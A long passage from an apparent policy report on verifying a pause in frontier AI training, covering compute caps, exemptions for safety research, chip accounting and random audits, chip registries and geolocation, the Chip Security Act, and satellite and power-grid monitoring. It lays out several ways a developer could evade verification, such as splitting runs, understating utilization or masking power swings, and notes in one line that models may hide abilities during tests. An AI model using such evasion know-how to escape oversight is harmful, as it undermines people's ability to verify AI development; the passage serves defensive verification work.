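| No more than 10²⁴ FLOP of training per model during the pause | Yes, after about 26 hours |
| A limit on perplexity after pretraining | No |
| A limit on a capability score | Only if the improved model crosses it |
| A waiting period before a new model may do AI research | Not unless the improved model starts such work too early |
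| No research that advances capabilities | Yes |
| Chips only for outside customers | Yes |

The run would fall below the European one-third threshold even if that test applied, because 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is only 27% of the original compute. The guidelines also accept compute estimates with a 30% margin of error, so the entire run could fall within the error allowed in the developer's original figure.

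Chip records would show a verifier 100,000 busy chips and no pretraining, and the developer could truthfully say that the cluster was running inference 80% of the time. Better evidence would come from inside the company, such as sets of graded tasks, a series of new checkpoints and 4 trillion tokens that no customer had requested. Records of the computation would also help, but the verifier has to convert them correctly. The chips in this example average only about a quarter of their pretraining speed, so multiplying chip-hours by the pretraining speed would overestimate the compute about fourfold.

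How much the developer gains depends on how much compute it had already used for RL. If it had used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the extra work would multiply the total by 1.8, about a quarter of the way to a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If it had used only a tenth as much as the new run, the total would grow elevenfold. On Amodei's account, the developer would gain about four times as much from the same five weeks in the second case as in the first. An outsider who doesn't know how much RL compute the developer had already used can't tell which case applies.

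Even the first row of the table may become uncertain. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual separate training stages with a unified method that mixes other training data into the RL updates. The unified method did better at small and large compute budgets, but the staged one sometimes did better in between. If frontier developers adopt something similar, "no new pretraining" will need a much more careful definition.

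### Whether to exempt safety research

A ban on all training would be simpler to check, but it would stop much of the work a pause is supposed to make time for. Researchers fine-tune models to remove dangerous behavior, and deliberately train flawed ones to see whether their tests can catch the flaws. For example, Anthropic can only find out whether it has repaired its defective RL environments by training a model in them. The verifier may need an exemption too, since fine-tuning is one way to expose abilities that a model hides during tests.

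The objection is that developers can label almost any capability project as safety research. Training a coding agent to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. In its projections, AI Futures Project assumes that safety research using 25% of a company's compute would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% directly to capabilities.

An exemption for "small experiments" could allow more work than the name suggests, because a pause that stopped only final training runs might leave most of a developer's research budget untouched. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased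 models and other research. The shares of actual computation could differ from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

There is a strong case for exempting some safety research, because a pause without any would only postpone the problem. But the exemption should depend on a project's size and results rather than on what the developer calls it.

### Caps, declarations and tests

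A compute cap per project is the easiest of these controls to state. Under a cap of 10²² FLOP, a developer could train the trillion-weight model on about 1.25 billion tokens of its own attempts, or 125,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. That is enough for many safety fixes and only 1/3,200 of the compute for the RL run in the example. But 125,000 attempts is not far below the 205,000 in the olympiad project, so a sizeable gain in one narrow skill might still fit under the cap.

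A developer could get around a cap by splitting a large project into small ones, each starting from the checkpoint that the last one produced. The cap therefore has to apply to all versions of a model combined, and the company's total needs a limit too. The cap should also cover every part of the RL loop. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides RL compute into generating attempts, updating the policy (the model in training) and running the models that give feedback. Declaring all three figures would make it harder for a developer to hide work in a category that nobody counts.

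Declared purposes are weaker evidence, since a verifier can't inspect an intention. They become useful when the developer has to specify beforehand which model it will train, on what data, with how much compute and what result would count as success. The developer would then have to explain why a project to reduce deception spent most of its compute on difficult programming tasks. AI Futures Project also suggests requiring that 5% of compute go to published safety research at first, a share low enough to be tolerable even if all of it advanced capabilities, and raising the figure only if the results look good. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold sensitive details from publication, but the auditors would see the complete records.

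Testing a model's capabilities before and after a project measures the project's effect directly, but the result can depend on how long the model's answers are allowed to be. In the Qwen experiment, a tester who allowed only short answers would have reported a large improvement, while one who allowed long answers would have reported a decline. The verifier should therefore test both versions of the model at several reasoning lengths.

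Small gains can also add up. The best open models improved by about 13 points a year on the capability scale Ivanov used, or a little over three points in three months. Ten safety projects that each added a third of a point could match that three-month gain, even though each project's effect would be too small to distinguish from noise. The verifier should compare each new version with a checkpoint saved on the first day of the pause rather than with the previous version. If the new version comes with better tools, the verifier can give the old checkpoint the same tools and see how much of the difference remains.

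## Can counting chips and computing time rule out a large training run?

Any cap on training compute assumes that a verifier can find out how much computing the developer did. The most direct way to find out is compute accounting. A developer has a limited number of chip-hours, and a large training run uses tens of millions of them. If the verifier can establish where nearly all of the hours went, too few remain for a secret run. The procedure has five steps:

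1. List every AI chip that the developer can use, whether it owns the chip or rents it.
2. Confirm that the chips exist and are where the list puts them.
3. Record what each chip did in each hour, including idle time and repairs.
4. Check a random sample of the records.
5. Add up the hours that remain unexplained and calculate the largest run they could have supported.

The result is an upper limit, such as "no run above 10²⁵ FLOP took place on these chips in March". It doesn't cover chips missing from the list.

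### Where the idea comes from

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed the basic scheme in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in its memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how those weights were produced. Someone would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could amass a large stock of untracked chips. Inspectors would need to examine only some of the chips, because a large run uses thousands of them for weeks and would leave traces on many.

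Scher and Thiergart (2024) took up the idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report dated November 2024 and posted as a preprint in June 2025. They describe compute accounting for a single data center. The operator keeps a registry of what the chips do, the verifier checks that the registry is correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. They call that last step non-trivial and refer readers to forthcoming work by a group at the think tank RAND and elsewhere.

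*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the developer produce its declared models and outputs in the way it claims? Do those models have the required properties? Is all the use of known data centers accounted for? Does anyone have hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips? Compute accounting mainly answers the third question, and tracking chips helps with the fourth.

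Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. A complete version of any one layer could in theory verify compliance on its own. The framework covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it fits a ban on frontier pretraining better than a ban on small experiments.

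One problem they list as unsolved is that a verifier can confirm a declared job is real, for example by re-running part of it on a computer both sides trust, and still not know how long the job took. Suppose a developer reports that its training jobs run at 40% of the chips' top speed when they run at 50%. Each job then finishes in 80% of the declared time, which leaves a fifth of the declared training hours free for hidden work even though every job in the records is genuine. The verifier therefore needs its own estimate of how fast a well-run job would go.

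### Could not, or did not

A verifier can rule out a group of chips by showing either that they could not have been used in a large training run or that they were not. Scher and Thiergart use both approaches.

The first way requires less knowledge of what the developer is doing. A verifier might exclude chips that are unsuited to training, or data centers with very few AI chips. But developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could split a large run across sites with around 5,000 chips each, so a verifier facing a determined state might have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

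Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights, which takes far more data than sending text in and out during inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could still serve text to customers. At the chip speed assumed in earlier examples, it could do about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training in three months, well below the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per model in the clause drafted above. With chips two and a half times as fast, it would come within 2% of the limit.

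A slow link would also hamper reinforcement learning. Chips that generate attempts periodically need a fresh copy of the weights, which is roughly a terabyte for a model with a trillion weights. At one megabyte per second, which is plenty for text, sending a single copy would take more than 11 days. A developer could partly get around this by training only a small add-on to the model and sending that. Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code. The verifier would still need physical access, because anyone could undo the restriction by plugging in a cable.

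The second way is to check what the chips did. It suits chips that the developer needs for legitimate experiments, but it is more intrusive and depends on the records. A verifier could combine the two. If 60,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips were in restricted groups and served customers, only the other 40,000 would need detailed accounting.

### How large a run fits in the gap?

The time that a training run takes is

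t = C / (n × s × u)

where C is the run's compute in FLOP, n the number of chips, s the top speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u the utilization, meaning the fraction of top speed that the job achieves.

Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, a developer with 100,000 such chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the verifier has accounted for 95% of the chips, the remaining 5,000 would need 20 times as long, about 580 days. A three-month pause would end long before then, so the verifier can tolerate a 5% gap for a run of this size.

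The gap would be just as large if no chips were missing but each of the 100,000 had 72 unexplained minutes a day. The developer could train on the whole cluster for those 72 minutes, save a checkpoint and continue the next day. The verifier therefore has to add up unexplained hours as well as look for missing chips.

The result is much less comfortable with newer chips or smaller runs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, are roughly 2.5 times as fast at the same numerical precision, and calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can double the speed again. This is how long 5,000 unexplained chips would take at 40% utilization:

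| Size of run | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 58 days | 23 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 580 days | 230 days | 116 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16 years | 6 years | 3 years |

A frontier run can also be smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP, as most of Anthropic's were in 2026. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 58 days on 5,000 of the fastest chips in the table. Other developers may use more compute per model, but a verifier can't assume they do.

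With the same 5% gap in a fleet of a million chips, every time in the table shrinks to a tenth.

The verifier would need much more precision for the clause drafted earlier. Just 325 H100-class chips could reach the clause's per-model limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 89 days. To rule that out, a developer with 100,000 chips would have to account for 99.7% of its chip-hours, and ordinary breakdowns could easily leave more than 0.3% in doubt. The limit of 10²⁵ FLOP for all training combined requires accounting for about 97%. Accounting can plausibly support the combined limit, but the per-model limit would need other evidence, such as access to the models themselves.

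### How many records to check

No verifier could examine every hour of every chip, but a fairly small random sample can expose widespread lying. Suppose that 5% of the records are false. One random check misses the false ones with a probability of 0.95, and n independent checks all miss them with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. With 59 checks,

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

so the verifier finds at least one false record with a probability of 95%. The number doesn't depend on whether there are ten thousand records or ten million.

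This calculation assumes that the developer hands over its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, since it could otherwise correct just those. It also assumes that the choice of records is truly random and that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the verifier needs 119 checks.

The records also have to cover equal amounts of computing. Suppose a developer files one record per job, and one of its 10,000 jobs is a secret run that used 5% of all chip-hours. A verifier who picks 59 jobs at random has a 0.6% chance of picking the secret run. To restore the 95% chance of catching it, the verifier should pick 59 chip-hours at random and examine the job each one belongs to.

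A verifier needs more checks to catch a smaller lie. For the 325 chips above, a developer would need to falsify roughly 0.3% of its hours. To have the same chance of catching that, a verifier would have to make nearly 1,000 perfect checks. Re-running work for each check could require the verifier to have a sizable cluster of its own.

Even if 59 sampled records all prove true, slightly under 5% of all the records could still be false. If 5% or more were false, the verifier would probably have found a false one in the sample. The developer could use the chip-hours covered by false records for training, along with the hours it never explained. In the 100,000-chip example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 580 days using only an unexplained 5% of chip-hours. False entries for nearly 5% of the rest would cut that to about 300 days.

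Honest mistakes can cause false alarms. If 1% of an honest developer's records contain clerical errors, 59 checks have a 45% chance of finding at least one. The verifier needs a way to follow up, such as drawing a second sample from the same cluster, before it accuses anyone.

### Building and checking the list

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because covert sites may be hard to find, many small sites can work as one, and few companies can make advanced AI chips. A chip registry would ideally begin at the factory, with a serial number for each chip and a record of each time it is sold, moved or scrapped. Owners of chips already sold would have to declare them, and inspectors would have to check those declarations.

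Counting chips is the most readily available method. Inspectors visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, given access. The job is large but manageable, since 100,000 chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks fill about 1,400 racks. Inspectors could count the racks, open a random selection and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records.

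As of December 2026, no public registry covers all of a frontier developer's chips, though some manufacturers have partial records. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks the location of its own AI chips across all its data centers. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about as many as one large cluster contains. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department uses the resulting records in its audits.

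For verifying a pause, proof of a chip's identity may be more useful than its location, since it would help a verifier confirm that a listed chip actually exists. But Nvidia's new requirement doesn't apply to American data centers, and the tool covers only Nvidia's products, while Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon.

Sales records can be badly wrong. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress in December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China despite US export controls. His defense was that Nvidia hadn't known. Whether a developer could hide chips through partners or foreign subsidiaries is a separate question, but a registry based only on what the manufacturer believes would not be enough to rule it out.

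### Locating a chip by signal delay

A verifier can check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The real distance is usually shorter, because networks add delays. The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply but can't make it look closer. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

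The method fails if someone extracts the private key, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Any device near the server could then answer in the chip's place. If the owner disconnects a chip, it doesn't answer at all, and the verifier has to decide how long a chip can go without answering before that becomes suspicious.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers of this kind of location check have demonstrated it on H100s. The check can show which country a chip is probably in, which is usually what export officials want to know. A pause verifier needs to know which building and cluster the chip is in, and the check could barely distinguish two data centers on opposite sides of a city.

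Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). All of those chips could have passed a location check. A developer that has paused could likewise rent chips that are where their owner says they are, so a registry has to list users as well as sites.

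### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. It was not law as of 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, an article circulated by Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), reported that senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defense act, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiations on that act were still under way in November. On 5 December, EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reported that two House panels were pressing for export-control legislation by the end of the year.

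The Senate bill would require location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House version allows a year and lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move things out beforehand. The same applies to counting chips during a pause.

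The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require its own tool makes it harder to believe that tracking is infeasible, although the company has declined to say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

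A more serious worry is that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that it can't be read as requiring kill switches or other mechanisms that impair a chip. That answers the fear of deliberate sabotage, but the location software could still have ordinary bugs.

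The act would be of limited use for verifying a pause. The House text covers chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not produce a list of the chips that OpenAI or Anthropic uses in the United States. Two other ideas are closer to what a pause needs. The Senate version would order a study of additional security methods, including ways to verify a chip's workload. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a license to operate, and the license would be checked before the chip could connect. If that rule also applied to chips in the United States, the licensing records would amount to a registry.

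### Monitoring built into the chips

With Shavit's snapshots, inspectors would not have to rely on records that the developer writes. Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any layer. Some of these features are already common. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing protects data while the chip processes it and can produce a signed statement of which software is running. Companies use these features to protect themselves and their customers. Turning them into a reliable log for an outside verifier is harder, because the chip's owner may be the attacker and keeps the chip in its own building for years. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips might have to be replaced.

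Scher and Thiergart also discuss putting a secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip can communicate with. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But most of the methods in their report would need years of research. Baker and colleagues likewise expected that people could still get around the technical layers until much more work had gone into them.

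Scher and Thiergart propose making up for the missing technology with on-site inspectors, who can often do what the chips can't yet do. For a pause in early 2027, the records would have to come mainly from the developer's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. Developers already need such records to run their clusters, so nobody would have to invent a new system. But the developer's engineers can edit the records, so an inspector would want a copy every day, before anyone at the company could know which hours the inspector would ask about.

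## What can be seen from outside a data center?

Inspectors need the developer's cooperation to get scheduler records and chip counts, but they can collect some other evidence without it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that a state can use without another state's permission. The paper lists satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence among them. Much of this evidence can be bought or found in public files, so journalists and rival companies can use it too.

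### Images, permits and purchases

Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment, generators and electrical substations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts need pixels of 50 centimeters or less to identify these features, and commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images, but their ten-meter pixels show little more than cleared land and new roofs. Old images are easier to get than new ones. Since a finished data center looks much the same from month to month, the Federation considers satellite images better for tracking construction than operations.

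Images can expose a false statement about construction. In April 2025 the data center developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that part of the foundation was still missing, though Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In Memphis, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, though xAI had permits for only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

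Infrared images show heat, which working chips produce in large amounts. Wasil and colleagues think this heat is difficult to mask, although an operator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine whether a data center is operating, according to its *Methodology*. But training a model and running a chatbot heat the air in the same way, so these images don't show which one the chips are doing.

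Building and air-quality permits describe a site before it exists, sometimes years before. Backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application usually gives their number and power. Their combined power is often close to the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest AI data centers. Plans also change after the permit is granted.

Purchases also leave records. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power that goes to the computing equipment), and spending on that scale is hard to keep out of a company's accounts. A surge in chip imports could reveal an undeclared buildup, unless the buyer uses shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. But these records lag behind events. Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale, and listed American companies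 publish their accounts quarterly. A two-week pause would not show up in a quarterly total, and the developer would keep paying for its chips during the pause anyway.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so its cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model, which is fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) for these towers. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW under standard conversions.

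The next step is

IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

where the overhead accounts for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment. Epoch AI normally assumes that a Google site needs at most 1.2 times as much power in total as its computing equipment does, so the building's IT power would be somewhere between 175 and 210 MW. To get the number of chips, the group divides IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. It usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

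Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s for the whole Omaha site. The entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but labels this "speculative".

The match with the permit was unusually close. Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI thinks any given estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that means roughly 170 to 330 MW, or 142,000 to 279,000 H100s if the assumptions about the chips are right. The low estimate is 57,000 H100s below the central one, and that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks. So the method can show that a site is big enough for a frontier run, but it is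 far too imprecise for the compute accounting described earlier, where even a 5% gap could matter.

More sources help in estimating a building's power. Epoch AI has six for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them. That matters for Anthropic, which uses Amazon's chips. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expects Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

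Epoch AI argues in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the chillers at large sites are hard to hide. But as of 3 December 2026, the group estimated that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Many sites below 100 MW are missing. The estimates can also be out of date. Epoch AI had last updated the Omaha entry on 3 September, before the date TechSpot gives for the start of OpenAI's second pause. A later section covers the harder problem of finding deliberately hidden sites.

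### From electricity to computation

Capacity limits what a site could do, while its electricity use gives some idea of what it did. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a data center's energy consumption into an estimate of its FLOP. By Epoch AI's figures for Omaha, each H100-equivalent needs about 1.2 kilowatts. At the chip speed assumed in earlier examples, and with another 20% for cooling and other overhead,

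10²⁶ FLOP / (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × 1.2 kW × 1.2 ≈ 100 gigawatt-hours

which is about four weeks of full power for one building in Abilene. If a site used only 10 gigawatt-hours in a month, it could not have done much more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training at that efficiency. Newer chips do more calculation with the same energy, so the verifier has to know which chips are inside. Wasil and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind may catch only large violations.

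The verifier also needs to measure the whole power supply. Colossus and the Abilene site both have gas turbines, whose output a grid meter could miss. A sudden drop in power drawn from the grid also doesn't prove that chips have stopped. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that data centers in Northern Virginia moved roughly 3,000 MW of demand to backup power after a transmission line fault on 22 July 2026. Someone with only the grid data might have thought that much of the world's AI computing had shut down.

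Utilities have detailed readings of a data center's power use within seconds, but outsiders rarely get them, and a foreign state might have to obtain them by espionage. In May 2025, the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and would get another 150 MW that fall. Such figures help in estimating capacity, but they don't show how heavily the chips were used on a particular day.

### Why training makes power demand swing

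Power use also fluctuates in a regular pattern, which might reveal more than the total does. In large training runs, thousands of chips each process a share of a batch of data, then exchange their corrections to the weights before any can begin the next batch. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that chips run close to full power while they calculate and can fall close to idle power while they exchange data or save a checkpoint. In the paper's measurements from a real training job on H100s, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

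*EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw drops by 80% within milliseconds when it pauses. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them pausing together would cut demand by 28 MW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, warns of swings of hundreds of megawatts in a white paper cited in E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. Such swings can damage power plants if they occur at the natural frequency of a generator's shaft.

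Ordinary data centers run many unrelated jobs whose power fluctuations tend to average out, so a utility could in principle infer from a strong, regular swing that a large training run was under way. A case from Virginia suggests that this would be difficult. In July 2025, after a line outage, the utility Dominion Energy noticed power swings of 10 to 15 MW. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a 100 MW data center, where the pattern had been present before the outage.

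They then looked at about a year of data. In the summer of 2024 the load had mostly swung at 0.7 Hz, a pattern that never returned. The most common frequency over the year was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz pattern that had caused the alarm appeared only after almost a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The measurements didn't identify the jobs behind these patterns, so the changes may not mark training runs starting and stopping. A new software version or a different batch size might also change the rhythm.

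A regular swing in power draw may not come from AI. In October 2024 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, recorded one from a cryptocurrency mine. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) reports that ERCOT's standard grid sensors showed a swing of 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz, when the true swing was 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The sensors reported too infrequently to follow a swing that fast, but they work well for swings below 2 Hz, where much of the training signal lies.

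Reinforcement learning, the main kind of training that OpenAI paused, would probably be harder to recognize than pretraining, because chips generating text don't all need to pause together.

### How operators flatten the pattern

Grid companies want to eliminate these swings. Chatterjee and colleagues list several proposed limits, including one from ERCOT on repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds. Limits are hard to set because a data center's load pattern "can change with software" (Zhang and Rose, 2026, *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*). In November, NERC and the grid operator PJM sent the federal energy regulator separate proposals on computational loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

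One way to comply is to give the chips filler work whenever training pauses. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* reports that Meta's engineers did this with dummy calculations, using a setting they called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup". Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that detects an idle chip and starts filler work on it within about five milliseconds. The filler could be a useful low-priority job, but switching between real jobs is slow, so engineers usually prefer multiplications whose results are discarded. Newer Nvidia chips can also enforce a minimum power level. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power, the training job used 10.5% more energy.

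Energy storage can smooth power swings with less waste. EasyRider, a prototype power supply for a rack of chips, spread the 80% drop over tens of seconds. Nvidia sells racks with built-in energy storage, which it says can cut peak grid demand by up to 30%, and xAI installed large Tesla batteries at Colossus. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes another power supply that filters out the swings.

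A flat power curve is therefore no reason for suspicion, since an honest developer has to protect the grid too. The signal will probably fade as these measures spread. But the storage in a rack lasts only seconds or minutes, and Choukse and colleagues consider it too expensive to build enough even for the start and end of a run. Batteries can therefore hide the rhythm of a training run, but not a two-week drop in a site's demand. A developer could hide even that drop by running filler work on idle chips, though it would have to pay for the electricity. It can't make a site that is training look idle, because training uses power.

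### What a pause would look like

Suppose a site has the equivalent of 200,000 H100s and uses 240 MW for computing, and the developer stops a training run that occupies half the chips. If those chips sat idle and all their equipment used 80% less power, the site's demand would fall by 96 MW, which a utility would almost certainly notice. But OpenAI kept smaller runs and evaluations going during its August pause, and it had customers to serve. If three quarters of the freed chips moved to other work that used similar power, demand would fall by only 24 MW, or 10% of the site's computing load. Repairs or a week of low chatbot use could have the same effect.

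Detecting from outside a data center whether training has stopped is harder than some models of power demand suggest. For example, *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) assumes that inference runs on separate, low-power infrastructure, in which case a training site would run little else. The paper also notes that real measurements from next-generation data centers were not public. Epoch AI defines AI data centers more broadly, as sites that companies may use for experiments, training and serving models.

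Anthropic's delay would be even harder to see. The company postponed a run that had not started, so there was no load to switch off. An outsider would have to notice that power demand had not risen, and would need to know when and where the run was due to start. Satellite images wouldn't help, because the buildings and chillers would look the same either way.

A verifier therefore can't tell from steady or falling power use whether a developer has paused, as it claims. Even exact power figures wouldn't show whether a site's chips were training a model or running one. To find out, the verifier would need sensors inside the site or access to the computation.

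### Claims that outsiders can check

Outside evidence is much better for checking claims about capacity. If a developer promised not to expand during a pause, satellite images and permits could reveal a large new site months before anyone switched it on. They could also show that a developer left a data center off its list, although the images may not show who rents the chips inside. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements to their six layers of evidence, which seems right for a pause.

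Outsiders could also confirm that a whole site is idle if they can measure all its power, including on-site generation. A developer could therefore make part of its pause visible by shutting down an entire building instead of spreading the idle chips among busy ones. For one of the 147 MW buildings in Abilene, Epoch AI's cost figures imply about $2.7 billion of computing equipment, if the building's total power is 1.4 times its IT power. Assuming the equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for three months would waste about $135 million, before counting lost revenue. The shutdown would also provide no evidence about the developer's other buildings.

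## Can training be told apart from inference inside a data center?

A verifier inside a data center can measure the current flowing into a single chip and the data passing between racks, which satellites and grid meters can't do. Researchers have used measurements from the chips to tell training from inference with 97% to 98% accuracy. But they tested at most eight chips at a time, and a frontier cluster has 100,000 or more. Reinforcement learning is the hardest case, because most of it is inference.

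### How the two kinds of work differ

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so engineers spread each copy over a group of chips, often a rack. During pretraining, a cluster runs many copies at once. After each batch, the copies have to exchange their corrections to the weights, or they would become different models. Each list of corrections is called a gradient and has one number for every weight. For the hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at one byte per number, each gradient is about a terabyte.

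When a copy of a model serves customers, it receives a prompt and writes an answer independently of the other copies. The text also takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, a terabyte holds 250 billion tokens.

Training and inference also differ in their calculations. In inference, data passes through the model in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates corrections to the model's weights, and then an update, which applies them. The speed of the chip's memory probably limits the update, so the chip briefly draws less power.

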